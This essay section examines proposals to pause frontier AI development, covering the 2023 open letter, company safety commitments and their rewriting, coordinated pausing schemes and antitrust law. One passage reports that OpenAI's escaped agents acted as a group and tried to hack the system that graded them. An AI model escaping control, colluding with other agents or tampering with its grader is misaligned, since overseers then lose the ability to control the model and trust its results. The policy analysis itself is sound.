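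Critics also object to who made the decision at Asilomar. Nearly everyone with a say was a scientist, and many of them wanted to resume the work. AI developers meeting to decide when to end a pause would have the same conflict of interest, with far more money involved.

### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the companies did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check. Work to make existing systems safer and more accurate could continue.

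Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the letter did not say how to judge a model's power or how anyone would verify the pause. The early signers included Musk, Wozniak, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta did not sign. Unlike Berg's letter, this one came mostly from people who would not have to stop any work themselves.

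*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) found that almost none of the early signers it surveyed had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed the letter. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 signers, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of those. Some wanted to alert regulators or the public, and others wanted to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. One, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and self-selected, but Max Tegmark, the institute's president, gave a similar account to Albergotti (2023) in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. He said he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing one.

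OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had no immediate comment for Kahn, and an Anthropic spokesperson said only that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, soon called the matter "sort of a collective action problem" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*).

Over the next six months each of them pressed on:

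- OpenAI connected ChatGPT to outside services, launched a version for large businesses and added voice and images.
- Google merged its two main AI laboratories in April. In May it released a model called PaLM 2 and announced that it was training a stronger one, Gemini.
- Anthropic released Claude 2 in July.
- Meta released Llama 2, which anyone could download, in the same month.

Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) judged that the supposed pause had been "more like a firing gun".

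OpenAI may nonetheless have complied with the letter's literal terms, at least for a time. Sam Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some while. None of the models its main rivals released in those six months clearly surpassed GPT-4. Google is the most likely to have trained a stronger model during that period, because in December it presented Gemini as better than GPT-4 on most standard tests. Outsiders could not check any of this. And a company that keeps researching, hiring and buying chips while it prepares its next training run has hardly paused in the sense the signers intended.

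The letter did have political effects. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) reported more than 30,000 signers and cited hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law. The letter's influence is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which had already alarmed many people. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed, complained in the same statement that no new laws had passed.

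The episode supports only the claim that a pause agreement would not form. No leading developer agreed to stop, so it can't show whether developers would cheat on an agreement. Even the evidence that none would form is weak, because nobody had negotiated with the companies, offered them a way to check on each other or threatened a penalty. By September 2026 the companies' leaders were more receptive, but only to pacing.

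### Musk and xAI

Musk signed the letter while he was founding his own AI company, xAI. A timeline by OpenAI, which he has since sued, dates the company's start to March 2023, and it was incorporated in Nevada on 9 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* appeared 13 days later, but the institute had been collecting signatures for weeks, so he could have signed before or after the incorporation. He announced xAI in July.

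One suspicion is that Musk wanted OpenAI to pause while he caught up. The proposed pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so xAI, which had no model yet, could have reached OpenAI's level without breaking it. When Musk's lawsuit came to trial in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer, who had an interest in questioning his motives, implied that his safety concerns grew stronger whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

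The timing is also compatible with real fear, since players in a stag hunt will race if they expect the others to. Musk told a conference in June 2023 that he "didn’t think anyone would actually agree" and had wanted to put his view on record. After xAI released its first model in November, he said he had signed "knowing it was futile", as reported in Benzinga's *Elon Musk Admits Signing Open Letter On AI Limits 'Was Futile'*. If that is true, he cannot have been counting on the letter to hold OpenAI back. But he said so after the letter had failed, when he had nothing to lose by claiming low expectations.

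Musk's motive remains uncertain, but it is clearer that signing committed him to nothing. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports that when he was asked in court why he had not disclosed his new company, he replied that the letter was "just an open, non-binding letter". Berg had paused his own experiment before he asked others to stop, which is a far better sign of what someone will do than signing a letter.

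The same doubt applies to companies that are ahead. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leader, much as the 2023 terms would have benefited a latecomer.

### Would progress resume in a jump?

Opponents argued in 2023 that a pause would make AI more dangerous once it ended, because chips would keep improving while training stopped. The computing power that a given sum buys had been doubling about every two and a half years, and at that rate it would grow 16-fold over a ten-year pause. A developer could then produce a much stronger model in one step, without the intermediate models on which researchers might have found and fixed problems. This stored-up potential is usually called a hardware overhang.

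At that rate of improvement, chips would get only about 15% better during a six-month pause. But companies are buying chips much faster than chips are improving. If a developer's fleet quadruples every year, as in Epoch AI's illustration, it doubles during a six-month pause. A limit on new data centres would reduce that growth, but the 2023 letter did not ask for one.

A bigger problem is that research can continue while training is paused. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, while other research went on. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a model-based estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, so the developer would recover more than 90% of the lost time.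 Lifland thinks the true postponement is slightly longer. This is a forecast, but it supports the critics of the 2023 letter, which would also have halted training while leaving much of the research alone.

Restricting research appears to work better. The same group estimates that if developers waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research, and kept this up as progress accelerated, they would fully automate that research about two weeks later than otherwise. Lifland recommends a much longer wait.

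A pause could also end gradually. Under the 1976 guidelines, the riskier DNA experiments could resume only in laboratories with stricter containment. AI developers could similarly raise their compute limits in steps. Critics doubted that governments would manage this in an orderly way, particularly with foreign rivals catching up.

### Would alignment research have had anything to study?

Another objection was that a pause would have limited alignment researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models. Before 2020 they had no general-purpose models to test and relied largely on theory, which critics said had produced little of use. A pause would have returned them to a similar position.

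Amodei, who compared such research to experiments on bacteria, agrees that a pause "made little sense back then". He writes that the models of the day could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He thinks slowing down makes sense now, because developers could greatly reduce the risk if they spent an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability.

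He has an interest in this conclusion, since Anthropic became a leading developer in the intervening years. But he is probably right on the narrow question of research. In 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents acted as a group and tried to hack the system that graded them, and nobody could have learned about this behavior by studying GPT-4.

That incident also counts against the critics' claim that alignment was already going well in 2023. They based this claim on GPT-4, which training on human feedback had made helpful and mostly harmless. More capable models have turned out to be harder to control than one would have expected from GPT-4.

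The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group sceptical of such warnings, points out that three years after the letter "humans are still around" and American unemployment is only 4.3%. This is fair evidence that the world could survive the models that came soon after GPT-4, which are all that a six-month pause would have delayed, but weak evidence about models that do much of the work of building their successors. Some people who fear those later models also think the timing was wrong. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the letter a mistake and adds that he said so at the time.

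However, the research objection is flawed because, at any level of capability, somebody can argue that the next model would be a better subject for study, so there would never be a right time to stop. Amodei avoids this problem by saying the time has come, but he wants to slow down and still opposes a full pause. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He believes making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China would allow.

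The 2023 letter also called for measures that did not depend on stronger models, such as auditing rules, liability law and new regulators. A six-month pause might have helped with these but would have been too short to finish them.

### Would less careful developers have gained?

Critics expected a pause in Western countries to push research elsewhere. They predicted that some companies would secretly train models on rented chips abroad, that the least cautious researchers would move to countries without a pause, and that governments there would try to attract them. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to speak about the technology's dangers, also opposed the letter's request. Mollman quotes him saying "the research will happen in China if it doesn’t happen here". Tegmark told Albergotti that this worry was overhyped. He argued that China had restrained its technology companies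 more than America had, and that its Communist Party feared one of them might build a superintelligence and overthrow it.

Nobody paused, so neither prediction has been tested. The more immediate beneficiaries of a six-month halt in 2023 would have been American. Any company below GPT-4's level could have kept training until it reached that level, while OpenAI waited. Several developers would have been closer together after the pause than before it, and the formal models suggest that developers are most tempted to race, and are least careful, when they are nearly level. A rule that slowed every developer by the same proportion would avoid this, but it would require a much better measure of capability than "more powerful than GPT-4".

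Critics also worried about the power needed to enforce a long pause. As training becomes cheaper, more people can break a ban, and critics argued that enforcing one indefinitely would eventually require worldwide surveillance. It is hard to predict from past cases whether a temporary pause would turn into such a ban. The scientists who called for the DNA moratorium also asked for a meeting, and the moratorium ended there. Germany suspended its older nuclear reactors for three months after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and most of them never restarted.

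## AI companies' promises to stop, and how they were rewritten

The leading AI companies ignored the March 2023 request for a pause, but most of them have promised in writing to stop under conditions they chose themselves. OpenAI did so in its 2018 charter, and Anthropic did so in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.

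| Promise | Trigger | Who judges | What must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first | OpenAI | Competing with that rival, which OpenAI would then help |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 | A model's capabilities outrun the safeguards required for them | Anthropic | Training and deploying more capable models until the safeguards are ready |
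| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No safeguards can keep a model's risks below a set limit | Each company, using limits it sets itself | Developing or deploying that model |

None of these documents sets a penalty for breaking it. Each company could also rewrite its own rules, and by early 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all changed theirs to take account of what rivals do.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

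OpenAI wrote in its charter that it feared the late stages of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

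This was a promise to work with a rival rather than to pause. It would have removed one competitor from the race, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend, and left a single project in control of AGI.

To act on the promise, OpenAI's leaders would have had to decide that a competitor was close to AGI, ahead of OpenAI, and careful enough to deserve help. They stood to lose their business if they decided all three were true. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, because safety advocacy alone would be "insufficient", so even a sincere leader could have found a reason to carry on.

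In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as one of the ways the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome, alongside a cap on shareholders' returns. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025, and in April 2026 it published new principles without the promise to step aside, as Euronews (2026) reported. Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring.

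Wanting to spread control of AGI is a respectable reason for dropping a promise to hand the lead to one rival, but it was also a convenient one for OpenAI. By 2026 its closest competitor was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded with a strong emphasis on safety, so the promise was probably closer to applying than it had ever been.

### Anthropic's promise to have safeguards first

Anthropic built its 2023 policy from if-then rules. If a model gained a certain capability, such as being able to help make biological weapons, the company had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards. It called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned more.

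Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards were not ready in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also interprets the policy as a commitment to pause.

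Anthropic did the work the policy required for ASL-3. In May 2025 it activated the new safeguards, which included programs called classifiers that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. It says the burden on its operations was reasonable. It therefore never had to choose between breaking the promise and stopping.

But it had been editing the rules as it went. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records several earlier changes:

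- In October 2024, Anthropic allowed up to six months of improvements between full assessments of a model, instead of three.
- In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.
- In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it ruled that the ASL-3 security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It argued, for example, that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from ASL-3 models came mainly from large numbers of outside users. Those reasons may be sound, but a standard does little to bind a company that can lower it in the month it takes effect.

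### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds above which the company would consider a risk intolerable. A company would continue developing a model only if it judged that safeguards kept the remaining risk below those thresholds. If no safeguards could do so, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

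This is the closest the industry has come to a written agreement on stopping, and it covered companies in several countries. However, each company chose its own thresholds, so they promised to stop at different points. A company that set its thresholds high enough could keep its promise without ever slowing down. Its rivals had no common limit to hold it to and no right to inspect anything.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety testing. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The dispute was about openness rather than stopping, but it gives an idea of how enforcement worked, because nobody had the power to do more than write such a letter.

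### Clauses about rivals

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind introduced a condition, warning that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers did the same. The company said that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer of comparable models adopts them, and it presented these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a more specific clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets its safety requirements. The clause allows OpenAI to relax those requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Under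 the same framework, OpenAI must halt development of any model that reaches the highest risk level, "critical", until it has specified adequate safeguards.

These clauses resemble the conditional strategy that can sustain a pause in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and like it, they depend on seeing what rivals do. Outsiders can see when a rival releases a model, but they can only partly see how well the rival has protected it, and they can't see models the rival uses only internally.

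Safeguards could also weaken gradually. One careless release could lead a second company to relax its safeguards slightly, and a third could then cite the second to justify doing the same. OpenAI's condition that it must stay stricter than the careless developer limits how far it can relax its own safeguards, but that limit loosens as the least careful company's safeguards weaken.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

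On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. It put the stricter safety requirements among the industry recommendations, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. According to Firstpost, Anthropic confirmed to Business Insider that it would no longer keep its commitment to pause or delay models if their capabilities outpaced its safety measures.

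When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- The tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available before such studies finished.
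- Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness and growth. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade them to act.
- The safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had described a security standard for stopping the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and thought it would probably need help from national security agencies.

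Competition drove these changes. According to the new policy, if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

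The RAND finding explains why Anthropic could not promise to have the safeguards, but not why it could not promise to stop without them, since any company can stop training a model. The 2023 pause clause was meant for the case in which the safeguards came too late. Anthropic must therefore have removed it because of what it would lose by stopping alone. This supports the sceptics' first premise, and the evidence comes from a company that had made the promise and thought hard about keeping it. Anthropic gave up the promise before the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals went ahead, had occurred. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

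### What remains of the promise

Anthropic retained two conditional promises to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams.

If the company has such a model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to follow, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Similarly, the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race takes only as much care as its lead allows.

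If the company has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that safety argument, it promises to delay until it is at least as safe as they are. But neither promise applies when several developers are nearly level and one of them is careless, which is the most worrying case for a pause.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

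That is a stronger check than OpenAI's charter had. But the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Anthropic lists four further versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was in force in November, still has the appendix on competitors.

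Anthropic notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The company meets those requirements through separate documents, so its scaling policy remains voluntary.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research, the development a pause is most urgently meant to prevent. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a developer can reach it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have at the earlier rate. AI, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the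 doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' risk assessments, saw the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

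The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure reliably. If a pause depended on such a figure, whoever chose the measurement method would in practice decide whether to pause.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and it revised its filings with the US securities regulator over about two weeks. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. It also removed a line saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The day before, a document published with its newest model, Claude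 Mythos 5.2, had said the model fell short, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Relying on expectations lets a developer act earlier, because tests reveal faster progress only after the research that caused it. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Zinner points out that the company did not identify the future models in its filing, or say how much acceleration it expected or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said it made those redactions to avoid helping other developers speed up.

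The policy did not require Anthropic to stop. For a company at this threshold, it planned to:

- run ambitious research projects on security;
- record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats from people or from AI systems;
- test systematically whether its models are aligned;
- get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them;
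- report on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert.

The policy in force a year earlier had a similar threshold, for AI that dramatically accelerated progress, and barred Anthropic from training or deploying a model that crossed it without required safeguards. Anthropic may have been able to meet that rule too, but it would have had to show that it had, or stop. Later in November, it delayed training its next model, though the policy did not require it to.

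The conditional promises did not help here. For its promise to apply, Anthropic would have needed clear evidence that no rival would soon have a comparable model, but OpenAI was almost level with it.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic raised over $81 billion in a share sale, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. It also says Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and concludes that it is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the nonprofit's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

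The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a "rare coalition". They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Verdon presumably doesn't want anybody to pause, so the list is evidence of distrust in Anthropic rather than of support for a pause.

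Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organisers made three charges. One is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. This charge has some support, since Mowshowitz also concluded from the October filing that self-improvement was the company's core business plan and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it.

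They also cite the February decision to drop the promise to pause. Anthropic did weaken that pledge, but it published the new policy with a long explanation. "Quietly" better describes what happened in November, since Zinner looked for a separate announcement that Anthropic had met its threshold and found none in its newsroom or on its policy page.

The remaining charge is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. A month before the statement, Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended a leaked bill that the company had drafted for members of Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted to see in law. Mowshowitz replied that people who circulate a bill are asking for what is in it, and he considered this bill's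 terms bad.

The statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are also racing, but singles out Anthropic because of how it presents itself. It is fair to criticise hypocrisy. But a company that never promised to stop cannot be accused of breaking that promise, so executives elsewhere may decide that it is safer to promise nothing.

### Erosion or candour?

Sceptics of a pause can point to three leading developers that, within about a year, made their safety rules depend on what their rivals did or withdrew a promise to stop. Competition was among the reasons each time. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some thought no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. He also reports a worry that if Anthropic can't make the commitment, nobody else has much reason to.

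The more favourable reading is that a company should not make a promise it expects to abandon. Such a promise might lead regulators to delay a law because they believe the company will stop by itself, and rivals might plan around a pause that never comes. By saying openly that it will not stop alone, Anthropic tells everyone what would be needed to make it stop. It has also kept some of the smaller promises it made instead. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met a goal for testing its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons about three months early.

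Both readings fit the facts, and both imply that a promise one company makes alone won't last under competition. They differ on whether a joint promise would hold better. It could in a stag hunt, where each company prefers to stop if the others do, and a conditional promise is the natural first step towards a joint one. The case for candour therefore depends on whether Anthropic uses its freedom to help build joint rules.

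By early December, Amodei had published principles for AI legislation. Anthropic also planned to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). But the bill it had circulated in Congress did not address pace. Cimino said ideas such as those in Amodei's essay were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law.

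## A pause triggered by failed safety tests, and antitrust law

A joint promise would work better than the separate promises that OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote only if the same trigger applied to every company at once and someone other than the company judged whether it had been met. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme that could meet both conditions. But the versions that bind the companies to each other most tightly are also the most likely to break American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

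### How the scheme works

The scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people, finding software flaws or helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer treats similar models the same way, restricts access to any already on sale, and publishes no related research.
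3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

Alaga and Schuett leave the hardest definitions open, including what counts as failing a safety test and which models count as similar. They are also unsure whether developers should stop doing related research or only stop publishing it. This question matters more now than in 2023, because a developer that halts training but keeps researching loses very little time.

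A company that reports a dangerous model does not fall behind, because its rivals must stop too. This weakens the sceptics' premise that a company loses ground by stopping. But a rival whose own model passed would lose money because of another company's failure, so it would have a strong incentive to argue that its model is different. Companies might also abuse the trigger by failing a test on purpose. A leading company could do this to hold its competitors back, and a trailing one could do it to gain time to catch up.

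The pause also comes late under this scheme, since nobody stops until somebody has built a dangerous model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, firms are less willing to wait for safety research when capabilities are already far ahead of it.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that a developer should pause if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but it is much harder to make sure that developers actually pause.

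### Four ways to make companies comply

In the voluntary version, developers promise nothing, but the public expects them to publish test results and to pause after a failure, and whistleblowers may expose a company that does not. But developers can run the tests so that their models stay below the danger threshold. Alaga and Schuett would "strictly prefer" any of the alternatives to this version.

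Developers could instead sign a contract. They would hire an outside body to run the tests, notify each other of failures, monitor each other and pay penalties for breaches. Independent arbitrators would settle disputes. But courts in many countries rarely force a company to carry out a contract, so a developer could keep training and pay the penalty. A fixed fine would soon look cheap to a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue, and that cloud providers could change their terms of service to let them restrict computing power during a pause.

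Both versions depend on the public or rival companies noticing a breach. A developer could supply a dangerous model confidentially to a single client, and neither the public nor its rivals would know there was a reason to pause. If such deals bring in much of a developer's revenue, it will be most tempted to cheat in the cases that are hardest to detect. A law requiring developers to disclose these deals would help, but the scheme would then no longer be purely voluntary.

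A shared auditor would test every company's models to the same standard, tell all the companies when to pause, and decide when they may resume. Because it would have access to the models, it could catch some cheating by itself. Alaga and Schuett think this version of the pause comes closest to being both effective and achievable.

The plan is weak because auditing is profitable, so other auditors would probably enter the market. Developers could then choose a lenient one, and the auditors would need their own pause agreement. Clients might also sue an auditor that stopped their work. Even an honest audit can examine the wrong version of a model. Outside evaluators examined a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released.

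Lastly, a law could require the tests and the pause. A regulator could investigate, impose fines and decide when work may resume. Alaga and Schuett want this eventually, but they warn that laws take time, that companies may lobby to weaken them, and that a government friendly to industry may not enforce them.

### What American antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways.

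Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They would probably apply it to joint safety testing, such as OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 evaluation of each other's public models. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. A company that has made such an agreement cannot defend itself by showing that it had a good reason.

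An output restriction is an agreement between competitors to limit what they develop, make or sell. If oil companies agree to pump less, for example, the price of oil rises. AI developers who agree to stop training and releasing models would also be limiting what they sell. Under the per se rule, a sincere wish to prevent a disaster would not be a defense.

The Supreme Court's decision in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) suggests how a judge might treat a pause. The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited the number of football games each college could show on television. The court said that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because sports teams have to agree on some rules before they can sell any games. It still found the television plan unlawful.

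Developers could argue that AI also needs common safety rules. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks an independent auditor using objective tests would give them some basis for asking courts to apply the rule of reason. But the colleges lost their case, and the comparison to them is strained because they needed shared rules to offer a product at all, while developers would be agreeing to withhold one.

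The other case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), is worse for a pause. An engineering society had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that competing on price would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition is good for the public, and judges could not make an exception for an industry that considered competition dangerous. So even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count greater safety, the whole purpose of a pause, as a benefit.

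A court might be more lenient with AI developers because the harm they fear is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so a judge would have to decide that the scale of the danger makes a legal difference.

### The features that make a pause hold

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would expect to pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) replied that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against it. A plaintiff suing under Section 1 of the Sherman Act must prove that there was an agreement, and a company that pauses on its own has not made one. But an effective joint pause would need a firm commitment, a duty to notify the others, a way of checking compliance and a penalty for cheating,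 all of which would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

In models of repeated games, a price-fixing cartel survives if its members notice cheating quickly and can punish it. A pause survives under the same conditions, so a pause agreement that guards better against defection also resembles a cartel more closely. This helps explain why the antitrust problem is so hard to avoid.

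The table combines the protections in *Coordinated Pausing* with Felstead's assessment of the legal risk.

| Version | Protection against defection | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Publicity and whistleblowers | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Checks by rivals, and penalties | High, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Common tests by a body with access to the models | Between the two: easier to defend, but one company's failure still stops another's work |
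| Legal requirement | Investigations and fines | None, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Alaga and Schuett expected separate agreements with a third party to avoid the problem, though they noted they were not antitrust experts. Felstead is more doubtful, because each company would still be promising to stop when a competitor's model fails.

He finds a similar problem in the promise OpenAI made in its charter, and has since dropped, to stop competing with a rival that was close to AGI and start assisting it. OpenAI could lawfully have decided by itself to stop competing, but assisting the rival would presumably have required the rival's consent and therefore an agreement.

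### A lawsuit over talk of slowing down

Companies can be sued well before they sign anything. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which would leave subscribers with less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

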